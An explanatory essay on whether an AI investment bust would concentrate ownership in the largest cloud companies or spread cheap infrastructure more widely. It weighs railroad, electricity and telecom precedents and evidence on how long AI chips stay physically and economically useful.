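# Would an AI investment crash change who owns automation? Consolidation, technofeudalism and the economic evidence

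## The AI boom, what a bust is, and what is in dispute

The AI boom is the surge of investment in data centres, computer chips and power equipment that followed the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in late 2022. Most of the money goes on capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, not on running costs such as technicians' wages. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up company disclosures and found that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expected combined capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026.

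Many economists and investors suspect that the AI boom is a bubble, a period when assets are priced far above what their later earnings can justify. Internet shares in 1999 are the usual example. A bust is the fall in prices, lending and investment that ends a bubble. In the dot-com bust, the Nasdaq, a US share index heavy with technology companies, lost 80 percent of its value between its peak in March 2000 and October 2002. It took 15 years to regain its old high.

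The definition of a bubble refers to later earnings, so nobody can be sure of one while it lasts. A company whose shares look far too expensive may later earn enough to justify the price. Analysts at several large banks make roughly this case for AI, pointing out that today's biggest technology companies earn large profits, whereas most dot-com companies did not. On the other side, *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites a January 2026 survey in which chief economists listed the bursting of an AI bubble and the pressure of AI debt among their main worries. Ramzanali, a former White House science-policy official, told Washington Monthly (*Get Ready for the AI Crash*, 2026) that he began his inquiry without assuming there was a bubble.

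On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed more than 10 percent below its recent high, a fall that investors call a correction, as Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported. AI shares won back part of the loss a week later, though Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) described a market split between bargain-hunters and people worried about AI's costs, borrowing and returns. By the close on 4 December the S&P 500 stood at 7,297, one point below its level on 27 November. This is not yet a bust, because a bust also requires lending and investment to shrink, and share prices can fall a long way before either does.

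### The chain of money

Cloud companies and data centre developers raise money by selling shares and bonds and taking out loans, and they use it to build the centres and fill them with chips. They rent the computing power to companies that train and run AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell subscriptions and services to firms and consumers. Those customers' payments help repay the investors and lenders. For example, a law firm that pays for an AI assistant indirectly helps pay the interest on a data centre loan.

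Two kinds of company own much of the computing used for AI. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Amazon, for instance, rents computing to thousands of businesses and also runs a vast online shop. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller, usually indebted companies that rent out AI chips, and their customers include hyperscalers. If AI disappoints, Amazon will still have income from its shop, while a company that only rents out chips will have to repay its lenders from the rent alone.

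Even the largest companies have less spare cash than they did. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. A company that takes in $10 billion from its operations and spends $12 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of minus $2 billion. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A company with negative free cash flow may still report a profit, because it spreads the cost of a building over many years in its accounts. But it has to use its savings or raise money from outside, so its building plans come to depend on what investors and lenders think.

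The chain can break if firms and consumers buy less AI than the industry planned for. AI companies then struggle to pay for the computing they have promised to rent, and data centre owners struggle to pay their lenders. Investors react before any payments are missed. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) recounted that on 4 December, reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled nearly 20 percent short of its internal target coincided with sharp falls in Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing, and in the chip companies AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also fell further than the market that day, but it had other problems: a late financial filing, and a Senate hearing the day before about chips suspected of reaching banned buyers.

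A break can also start with investors, even while sales are growing. As Ramzanali describes it, investors in each kind of asset expect a return within a certain time and compare it with what they could earn elsewhere. If AI's expected returns look too small, too slow or worse than the alternatives, investors can refuse new money, pull out what they have put in, or insist on lower valuations. The alternatives have become more attractive. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5 percent on 4 December, so a bond fund will want a much higher return than that to finance an unfinished data centre.

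Financial trouble at a company in the middle of the chain would affect companies on both sides of it. If a neocloud cannot refinance a loan that has fallen due, its lenders lose money and grow wary of similar borrowers, and its customers lose computing they were counting on. A hyperscaler that cuts spending to save cash would hurt its suppliers in much the same way, and Ramzanali expects hyperscalers to cut first at the data centres they do not own.

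Chipmakers and cloud companies have bought large stakes in AI companies, which spend the money on chips and cloud computing. Ramzanali calls this circular equity financing, in which company A invests in company B and B uses the money to buy from A. Some of A's revenue is therefore money that A itself invested. If A stops investing, B orders less, so A's revenue falls at the same time as the value of its stake in B. Suppliers have long sold to customers on credit, but Ramzanali thinks they have never before bought shares in their customers on this scale.

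Whichever link fails, new spending stops but the existing machines stay in place. A data centre that can no longer earn back its cost is a stranded asset, and a buyer may get it after a bust for a fraction of what it cost to build. Chips, unlike railway track, lose their value within years, so the buyer has limited time to benefit from the low price.

### A slump in one sector or a crash across the economy

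Ramzanali describes two ways such a failure could unfold. In one, which he calls a sectoral bubble burst, the AI industry takes most of the damage. Borrowing becomes harder and more expensive for hyperscalers. They halt construction, lay off staff and contractors, automate more, demand more output from the remaining workers and cut research. Neoclouds and construction firms that depended on hyperscalers' spending go out of business, and retirement accounts lose value as technology shares fall.

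Ramzanali's model for this case is the dot-com bust. About 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs. Of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies launched in the boom, 4,800 had disappeared by mid-2003. Seven in ten of Americans' workplace retirement accounts lost a fifth or more of their value. The United States entered a recession in March 2001. Ramzanali notes that the attacks of 11 September made some of the figures worse. A slump can therefore be "sectoral", in that its losses are concentrated in one sector, and still bring a national recession.

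In an economy-wide crash, banks and funds that have lost heavily on AI lend less to everyone, including businesses with no connection to AI, such as furniture makers and hospital chains. Some insurers and investment funds may become insolvent. Households and firms read the news and spend less, and companies that depended on that spending lay off workers, who then spend less too. The precedent is the 2008 crisis, in which nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes. US household wealth fell by $17 trillion, or 26 percent, between 2007 and early 2009.

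Ramzanali argues that the two cases differ in how much of the economy depends on AI and how companies have paid for construction. He points out that seven technology companies made up 35 percent of the value of the US stock market in late 2025, and that AI investment accounted for most of US growth in the first half of that year. He cites an estimate that a fall on the scale of the dot-com bust could erase more than $20 trillion of household wealth. He also observes that the industry now uses private credit and special-purpose vehicles as well as its own cash and ordinary bonds. Private credit is lending by investment funds rather than banks, and special-purpose vehicles are separate companies that a firm sets up to borrow and hold assets apart from its main accounts. Much of the money in private credit belongs to pension savers and holders of life insurance, who may not know that they are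 lending to data centres.

Of the two, financing looks like the better guide to which kind of crash would follow. A shareholder who loses half of an investment is poorer but owes nobody anything. A fund that has borrowed to lend may have to sell whatever it can, and its own lenders may then face losses too. Much of the dot-com loss fell on shareholders, whereas the losses of 2008 spread through mortgages and the banks that held them. AI financing in 2026 has features of both, and because many of the loans are private, outsiders cannot easily tell how much debt there is or who holds it. Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact*, an October 2026 report written with the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, also argues that weaknesses in the financial system could turn an AI crash into a general crisis. Both publications argue for new regulation, which is easier to promote with a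 severe scenario, but the mechanism they describe did operate in 2008.

### Prices, ownership and power

People arguing about an AI bust tend to treat three questions as one: whether prices will fall, who would own the technology afterwards, and whether the owners would gain power over workers and governments. Knowing whether prices will fall would not answer the other two.

A fall in price does not by itself change who owns anything. If Microsoft's shares halved tomorrow, Microsoft would still own all its data centres. Property changes hands when a company fails, sells assets to raise cash or accepts a takeover, and who gets it depends on who has money to spend at the time. If a neocloud went bankrupt and its lenders sold its data centre for a third of what it cost, a hyperscaler might buy it, which would make the industry more concentrated. An electricity company or a pension fund might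 buy it instead, which would bring in a new owner. Ramzanali wants the government to turn such buildings into a public cloud.

Ownership does not automatically bring power either. One sign that owners have gained at others' expense is economic rent, which is income from controlling something others need, above what competition would allow. The owner of the only ferry across a river collects rent, and loses most of it when a rival ferry opens. Similarly, a hyperscaler could own many data centres and collect little rent if its customers could easily move their work elsewhere. Another measure is the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. If a country earns $100 and pays its workers $60, its labour share is 60 percent. If automation let employers produce the same income while paying workers $45, the labour share would fall to 45 percent, regardless of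 how many companies owned the machines.

Power over governments is harder to measure. It depends on election law, how much public services rely on a company's systems, and whether ministers believe they can let the company fail. A company might gain influence by coming close to collapse if its failure threatened enough pensions. Owners could gain the same influence without a bust, while share prices were rising.

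Four views of the matter compete.

- A bust would strengthen the largest firms, because they could absorb weaker rivals: Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, sees a precedent in the railroads, and Blakeley (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, thinks Big Tech is organised well enough to profit from the concentration that would follow.
- A bust would spread the technology, because investors would take the losses and others would get the equipment cheaply: Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could be the buyers, as after the telecoms industry's fibre-optic bust.
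- "Technofeudal" power would outlast a bust, because the owners of digital platforms live off rents that, in the account of the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, have already displaced markets and profit at the centre of the economy.
- AI's success is the real danger, because machines that did most of the work would free their owners from needing workers and so could produce an automation oligarchy, rule by the small group that owns them.

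Wheeler and Nandlall disagree about who would buy from desperate sellers, but they could both be partly right. A utility might take over a bankrupt developer's buildings and power lines while a hyperscaler bought the AI company that used to rent them. Utilities and infrastructure funds are large institutions themselves, so it is unclear how far selling to them would spread ownership. Varoufakis's argument depends on platform rents being as durable as he believes, which a crash would test. The feared automation oligarchy could emerge without a crash, but only if the technology works well enough to replace most workers and its owners keep the proceeds.

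## The view that a bust would leave the largest firms stronger

Tom Wheeler and Grace Blakeley both expect an AI bust to leave the biggest technology companies more powerful than before. Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, thinks regulators could prevent this by acting first. Blakeley, a left-wing British writer on economics, thinks capital tends to gather in a few giant corporations anyway, and that a crash would concentrate it further.

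Blakeley (2026), in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, gives the fuller account of how a bust would strengthen the largest firms. In this account, AI companies hoped to dominate their market as Google and Amazon had dominated theirs, but too many American firms are selling similar models and Chinese firms are selling cheaper ones. This competition helps to cause the bust, because investors stop supplying cash when they realise that some of their bets will not pay. Companies fail, and data centres are left without enough customers. By the time the boom resumes, at more sensible prices, a few giants have bought what remains of the others, which removes much of the competition. Cheap Chinese models would still be there, and Blakeley expects the surviving companies to lobby politicians to act against those models.

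The largest firms could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in a bust and still end up stronger relative to their rivals, provided the rivals run out of money first.

### From a credit squeeze to fewer suppliers

In *This is what a bubble looks like* (2026), Blakeley recounts a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that AI investment could end in a bust. Because so much of the boom is funded by debt, a sharp fall in asset values could lead to a credit crunch, in which even sound borrowers struggle to get loans.

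If credit tightened, lenders would prefer hyperscalers, which have other income, to a developer with one unfinished data centre. The way the industry raises money may add to this advantage. In the lecture *Data Centers*, the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argued that current financing methods preserve the hyperscalers' credit ratings and financial flexibility, even though they add debt. If that is right, the hyperscalers could still borrow when their landlords and suppliers no longer could.

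Indebted firms would then begin to fail. A firm that could not refinance a loan might default even if its data centre were full, and losing a large customer would be worse. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $22 billion from CoreWeave. If OpenAI could pay only half, Microsoft would lose far more money than CoreWeave but would be much more likely to survive.

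The companies that still have money can then buy what the others have lost. Lenders who have taken over a data centre may accept a low offer rather than wait for a better one that might never come. Engineers who have lost their jobs, or whose shares in a start-up have become worthless, are easier to hire, and a buyer can take on a team without buying the company, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection. The surviving companies may also gain customers without paying for them, because a hospital whose AI supplier has just gone bankrupt will probably want its next supplier to be one that it expects to exist in five years.

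Cloud companies would also have a head start because they already own stakes in AI developers. Microsoft owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, by West's figures. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, to argue that such deals tie the most promising AI developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. An AI developer in trouble would probably turn first to a cloud company that already owns shares in it, rents it computing capacity and is its largest creditor.

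This process leaves customers with fewer suppliers in a market that already had few. Wheeler said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of US cloud computing capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). He is concerned about what such companies can do to the businesses that depend on them. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), in which Wheeler compares AI with telecoms, describes AI as a stack of layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can hold back competitors in the layers above. For example, a start-up that sells an AI assistant to accountants may rent its computing, and perhaps its model, from a company that sells a competing assistant.

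Three hyperscalers with half-empty data centres might still compete hard on price for the same customers, at least until demand recovered, so having few suppliers does not guarantee high prices.

### A data centre sold for less than half its cost

A data centre that ruins one company could make money for another, as an invented example shows. A company builds a data centre for $10 billion. After paying for electricity, staff and repairs, it earns $1.5 billion a year from the site. Its capital cost, which is interest plus depreciation (the equipment's yearly loss of value), is 20 percent of the $10 billion, or $2 billion a year. The company therefore loses $500 million a year and eventually fails.

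Its lenders sell the site for $4 billion. At the same 20 percent, the new owner's capital cost is $800 million a year. The site still earns $1.5 billion, so the new owner makes $700 million a year with the same building, chips and customers.

The sale also puts pressure on competitors. A competitor that paid full price for a similar site still needs to earn $2 billion a year from it to break even, while the new owner needs only $800 million. If the new owner cut its prices until it only broke even, and the competitor matched them, the competitor would lose $1.2 billion a year, so one cheap sale could help cause another failure.

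But the bargain depends on having few bidders. The site would be worth buying at any price below $7.5 billion, because 20 percent of that is $1.5 billion. If five solvent companies wanted it, they would bid the price up towards $7.5 billion, and most of the gain would go to the failed builder's lenders. The site would probably sell for $4 billion only if hardly anyone else had money to spend or the other bidders expected it to earn much less than it does now. Those bidders may be right, since rents for computing would probably fall in a bust. If the site's earnings fell below $800 million, the new owner would lose money too.

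The age of the chips also matters. If they were close to obsolete, they would depreciate much faster, and at a capital cost above 37.5 percent a year even the $4 billion buyer would lose money. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, thinks that two-year-old chips would be nearly worthless to anyone trying to compete with the hyperscalers. Kshirsagar expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have enough cash coming in to keep replacing their chips. On this version of the argument, the giants would win by outlasting their rivals, whether or not they bought anything from them.

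On this arithmetic, the buyer could be one of the utilities or infrastructure funds Nandlall mentions instead of a technology company, and there are historical examples of several kinds of buyer.

### Who owned the railroads, power stations and cables afterwards

The US railroad crash of 1873 began much as Wheeler and Blakeley's argument would predict. According to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, the industry had paid for more than three-quarters of its construction by issuing bonds. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific Railroad, but he raised only $14 million and began lending the railroad his depositors' money. On 18 September 1873, the largest New York banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and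 his bank closed. Within two years, US railroads had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds.

According to Kshirsagar, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage by the early 1900s. A syndicate led by the banker J.P. Morgan combined bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway. Edward Harriman controlled the Union Pacific and the Southern Pacific. James J. Hill, who already ran the Great Northern, eventually gained control of the Northern Pacific, the line that had ruined Cooke.

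This took about thirty years, starting with the crash of 1873. Railroad building boomed and crashed again in the 1880s and the 1890s, and Morgan did not set up the Southern Railway until 1894. Morgan was a banker who had access to capital when the railroads did not, so the winners were not simply the largest railroads of 1873. The railroads are good evidence that repeated busts can concentrate an industry, but weaker evidence that the leading companies will keep their position through a bust.

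Railroad owners could charge more once their competitors were gone. In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025), the historian Richard White says that the western railroads eventually bought a steamship company that carried goods more cheaply than they could, in order to raise rates. Zuckerman writes in *AI’s railroad to corruption* that the era's industrialists turned their wealth into political power, partly by bribing politicians to overlook their monopolies. Many railroad owners still struggled to pay their debts. Kshirsagar's explanation is that much of the benefit of the railroads went to the farmers and businesses that used them.

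Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act only in 1887, fourteen years after the crash. According to Kshirsagar, the government took nearly two more decades to enforce limits on railroads effectively. The Sherman Act of 1890, still the foundation of US competition law, was largely a response to the railroads' monopoly power.

In electricity, by contrast, the giant itself collapsed. Samuel Insull built a utility empire in the 1920s, and when it failed in 1932 investors lost more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money. No larger company took over all of it. The restructuring left regional monopolies, and by the 1940s Americans broadly accepted that electricity supply was a natural monopoly, a business in which one supplier is cheaper than several, and that it needed either public ownership or regulation. Congress also acted much faster than it had with the railroads, passing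 the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 to break up the remaining combinations. A household in 1940 still had only one company to buy electricity from, but no one had replaced Insull in controlling utilities across the country.

Telecoms after 2000 fit Wheeler and Blakeley's view best. Many of the new local phone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and in 2002 WorldCom, a long-distance and internet carrier, filed for what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy in US history. Level 3, which ran a fibre-optic network, bought assets from several bankrupt competitors. In 2005 Verizon, a descendant of the old telephone monopoly, used income from its older business, which had millions of households paying every month, to buy what was left of WorldCom. That purchase of a failed challenger is probably the closest precedent for what a hyperscaler might do. Consolidation took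 about five years, and by the mid-2000s a handful of carriers owned most of the broadband infrastructure.

In this case regulation came before the bust. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to create competition between phone, cable and other companies, and the FCC followed it with more than 100 sets of rules and other actions. Thirty years later, Wheeler concluded that "scale won". Mergers had largely reassembled the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up in 1982. After the bust, policymakers argued for years about net neutrality, the principle that a carrier should not favour its own services over those of other companies, but they did not break up the carriers again.

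Telecoms companies have kept merging long after the effects of the crash wore off. In December 2026, Neenan reported that experts still expected more mergers (*Experts Expect More Telecom Mergers Before the End of Trump's Term*, 2026). Wheeler notes that ownership also became much more concentrated in broadcasting, which had no fibre networks to overbuild. A bust may therefore bring forward mergers that would have happened anyway. That would still matter for AI, because regulators and new competitors would have much less time to respond if consolidation took five years instead of thirty.

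### Cash, merger law and the next Google

Most of the would-be buyers already have negative free cash flow. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the largest technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. Ahamed thinks Oracle may have to scale back its plans drastically, which would make it more likely to sell data centres than to buy them.

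However, a hyperscaler can save a lot of cash by not building. At the rate planned for 2026, the five biggest spenders would together spend $4 billion, the price of the invented site, about every two days. The AI Now Institute, which West helps to lead, similarly argues in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that Big Tech's wealth lets it bear short-term losses that smaller firms cannot. It seems more doubtful that the hyperscalers would want the buildings. A company that has just cancelled its own construction for lack of demand has little use for somebody else's data centre, unless the site comes with something scarce, such as a large power connection. It might spend its money on customers and engineers instead, and someone else might buy the buildings.

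Merger law could also stop the largest purchases. Wheeler's warning depends on what regulators do, and Tech Policy Press argues that they should make cloud companies and AI developers unwind their stakes in each other before a crash. But mergers are harder to block during a bust. US law allows a buyer to argue that the target would otherwise fail and that no buyer less harmful to competition exists, and an official who rejects that argument may be blamed for the lost jobs. Some experts would not want the mergers blocked at all. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, calls the fear that dominant firms will stifle AI innovation mostly wrong, and prefers the Trump administration's attitude to large technology companies to that of the Biden administration or European regulators.

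The dot-com bust offers perhaps the best reason to doubt Wheeler and Blakeley, because some of today's giants were small when it happened. *A trillion-dollar game of corporate chicken* quotes Blakeley, who points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft survived that bust and expects them to survive an AI bust, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. But only Microsoft was already a giant in 2000. Google was a two-year-old start-up and Amazon was losing money. While the carriers were merging, the largest fortunes of the next two decades went to companies that used the carriers' networks, including Facebook, which was founded in 2004.

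Wheeler agrees that Google and Facebook began as upstarts, and attributes their success to open standards and to networks that let them reach any user. *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026) argues that Big Tech has since built a closed system on top of the open internet and now wants to become "Big AI" in the same way. Starting an AI company also costs more. Zuckerman observes that a student could create Facebook in a dormitory, whereas training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A new company could avoid that cost by using a model someone else has trained, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this easier.

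If the next Google rented its model from a hyperscaler instead, it would be in a weaker position than Google was in 2000. Phone companies could not easily tell which websites were succeeding, and few of them knew how to run a search engine. Kshirsagar points out that a company selling access to an AI model can see how much each customer uses it and for what kinds of task, and that Microsoft and Google already sell their own applications. The next Google might therefore have to buy its most important input from a competitor.

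## The view that a bust would spread the technology

Some writers accept that an AI crash would hurt, but they think it would leave behind equipment, skills and software that investors had paid for and everyone else could use cheaply. They hope for a repeat of what happened with fibre-optic cable, which ruined the people who paid for it but later helped Google and Facebook reach their users.

Kshirsagar doubts that AI will follow this pattern but gives good examples of it. Once Iowa farmers could ship grain to Chicago, they specialised in particular crops and bought machinery that only a larger market could justify. Electricity let factory owners give each machine its own motor, instead of driving all the machines with belts from one steam engine, so they could rearrange the factory around the work. The farmers benefited no matter which financier owned the tracks, so a bust can spread the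 benefits of a technology without spreading its ownership.

### Perez's sequence

The economist Carlota Perez turned this pattern into a theory in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five technological revolutions: the industrial revolution from the 1770s; steam and railways from the 1830s; steel and electricity from the 1870s; oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s; and computing and communications since the 1970s. Each takes 50 to 60 years and has a crash in the middle, according to Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez’s Deployment Framework?* (2026).

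During the installation period, before the crash, speculators pour money into the new technology, governments mostly don't intervene, and companies build more infrastructure than their customers will pay for. The crash and the social damage around it then push governments to regulate, and capital moves from speculation to production. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, and its users benefit from infrastructure that earlier investors overpaid for.

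Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, argues that a golden age needs new institutions as well as cheap infrastructure, and that for computing "the technologies are there, the politics are not". Her example is mass production, which began with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. It reached full deployment only in the boom of 1945 to 1971, after governments had created welfare states and a new international financial system. The Depression, Hitler and a world war came between the crash of 1929 and that boom. Perez also says that new giant monopolies typically appear around the midpoint of a technological revolution, so her theory is compatible with the consolidation that Wheeler and Blakeley expect.

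Perez places AI within the computing revolution rather than treating it as a new one, much as plastics belonged to the age of mass production. If so, an AI crash would hit a revolution that has already been through the dot-com bust, and it is unclear why a second crash would produce the new institutions that the first did not. She still sees a risk of a crash. Her website's press page, *in the press*, quotes her from August 2025 as saying that crashes had marked every cycle of innovation and that today's was no different.

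Five revolutions are a small sample, and a historian who picks the dates afterwards can fit them to a theory fairly easily. Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries offers a broader check. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that about 200 of them had booms that required a physical buildout, and that three in four of those booms ended in a bust. A bust does not always leave something useful behind. In the US nuclear power bust of the 1970s, utilities abandoned many half-built reactors that never produced any electricity.

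### What Thompson and Doctorow expect to remain

In *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in Stratechery in November 2025, the technology analyst Ben Thompson applies Perez's theory to AI. He argues that the internet became cheap to use because the companies that laid the fibre went bankrupt, which left it available for almost nothing. Borrowing from *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, he adds that bubbles speed up invention, because many people work on related problems at the same time and each invention makes the others more useful. In 1999, for instance, Microsoft was trying to beat the browser company Netscape and gave its own browser a feature that let a web page update without reloading. This made it practical to do office work in a browser, which eventually weakened the hold of Microsoft's own Windows.

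Thompson admits that chips are short-lived and that the more money goes on them, the more an AI bubble could disappoint. He places his hopes in new chip factories and power stations. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026), he had stopped calling AI a bubble by March 2026 because he thought AI agents were creating real demand for computing. His earlier argument still applies if he was wrong to change his mind.

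The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow is much more hostile to the AI industry, but he too expects a crash to leave useful things behind. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage* (January 2026), he predicted that most of the big models would disappear because their data centres would cost too much to run. chatainews' *Wasted capital* (2026) reproduces his list of what would remain: programmers skilled in applied statistics, cheap chips for people such as climate scientists and special-effects artists, and open models that run on ordinary computers. Those models can already transcribe recordings, describe images, summarise documents and edit photos.

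Doctorow expects the models to improve after a crash. In Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), he argues that American companies had little reason to make their models efficient while investors took heavy spending as a sign of progress. US export controls kept the best chips from Chinese engineers, so they had to use computing power more carefully, and after a crash engineers everywhere would have to do the same. He describes a dishwasher voice assistant that runs on a chip costing a few dollars and answers questions about the manual without an internet connection.

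The cheap chips are the weaker part of Doctorow's account. The same essay puts their working life at two to three years, citing Kshirsagar, and adds that hard use can burn them out in 54 days. If that were true, the climate scientists would be buying worn-out chips. The models are more likely to survive a crash, because a downloaded file does not wear out and a bankruptcy court cannot easily take it back from everyone who has a copy. But the models will become outdated unless somebody pays to train successors.

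### Rails, fibre and chips

Kshirsagar objects that cheap equipment helps newcomers only if it lasts. The table shows his estimates of useful lives and a figure for data centre space and power infrastructure from Microsoft's finance chief, whom Thompson quotes.

| Asset | Useful life |
|---|---|
| Railroad track from the 1880s | Still viable in the 1920s and beyond |
| Locomotives, rolling stock and terminals | 20 to 40 years |
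| Power plants and transmission lines from the 1920s and 1930s | 40 to 50 years |
| Fibre from the 1990s | Much of it still in use |
| Data centre space and power infrastructure | 15 to 20 years |
| AI chips | 1 to 3 years |

Fibre also stayed usable until demand caught up. Cable that looked wildly excessive in 2001 was fully in use by 2010, according to Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question*. An AI chip left idle for nine years would be almost worthless, yet customers may need years to find uses for all the computing capacity that companies are building. Ryan Cummings, an economist who spoke to Hendrix (2025) for *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, points out that even revolutionary technologies spread slowly, partly because firms have to work out how to use them.

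The estimate of one to three years therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is thin. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* relies on an unnamed Google architect's assessment of how quickly chips fail and on how quickly Nvidia brings out better ones. The first concerns physical wear, which stops a chip from working. The second concerns economic obsolescence, when a chip still works but customers will no longer pay enough to make it worth running.

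### Do the chips wear out?

According to the Google architect, a chip that is busy 60 to 70 percent of the time lasts one or two years, and three at most. The available evidence suggests that most chips last longer.

In 2024, Meta published one of the few detailed records of failures, from training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times. This may be the source of Doctorow's figure of 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost a little over 1 percent of its chips in those 54 days, or 8 to 9 percent in a year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still work after three years and more than half after six. Failure rates may rise as chips age, but 54 days is too short to tell.

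Older chips are also still earning money. Nvidia's finance chief has said that chips the company shipped six years ago are fully utilised, according to *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim leaves out any chips that have already failed. Rental contracts are better evidence, because customers have agreed to pay. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes CoreWeave contracts for the A100, the H100's predecessor, that run into 2029.

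### Do they become obsolete?

Experts differ on how quickly AI chips become obsolete. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?*, the economist Tim DeStefano estimates that chips may last five to ten years physically but only three to five economically. The computer scientist David Bader estimates that they are useful for training new models for 18 to 24 months, and for another five years for inference, which means running finished models for users. By his estimate, a two-year-old chip could be useless to a company training a leading model but still have most of its useful life left.

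Large technology companies generally spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks this is far too long and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro considers such fears overstated (Fortune, 2025). The companies also disagree with each other. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. These schedules are managers' forecasts, not evidence of how long the chips will be useful.

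Rents are more informative. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), Kshirsagar noted that the hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 to $2.10 in December 2025, and that an A100 rented for $1.35. He thought these rents barely covered operating costs. He also predicted that once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became widespread, H100s would not be worth running at any rent in data centres short of power, because Blackwell chips do much more work with the same electricity.

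So far, rents have risen. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) put the price of renting an H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, up 22 percent in a month, and attributed the rise to a shortage of newer chips. Prices are volatile and vary by measure. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that customers were paying $2.74, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. Even the lower figure is above the $2.10 that Kshirsagar reported, although it comes from a different index.

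The H100 went on sale in 2022, so a three-year limit looks too short for the market of 2026. Kshirsagar could reply that Blackwell chips are still too scarce to test his prediction. A bust would end that scarcity and push rents down. But it would also leave data-centre operators with spare power and little money for new chips, so they would have much less reason to replace old ones. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. Even with staff, space and repairs to pay for, an owner who had bought the chip cheaply could keep it running at a much lower rent than today's.

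Demand for open-weight models could also help. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that older chips stay useful for longer when people run such models themselves, though Ornn operates a market for computing and would benefit from longer chip lives.

Resale prices have held up less well than rents. A100s that cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 were selling for $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, according to *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) by Standard Mobile Company, a dealer in used equipment. That is a loss of about 70 percent in roughly three years, which implies a life of a little over four years if chips lose value evenly. A chip with a six-year life would have lost only half its value by then, and one with a three-year life would have lost all of it. Ground News' *AI's $400 bn problem* summarises a report of steeper losses, of up to 90 percent in three to four years.

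### What a two-year-old chip is worth

Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000, roughly what Kshirsagar says CoreWeave paid for each H100. If the chip loses value evenly over three years, it is worth $10,000 after two years. If it loses value evenly over six years, it is worth $20,000 after two years. For a company with 100,000 such chips, the difference is $1 billion.

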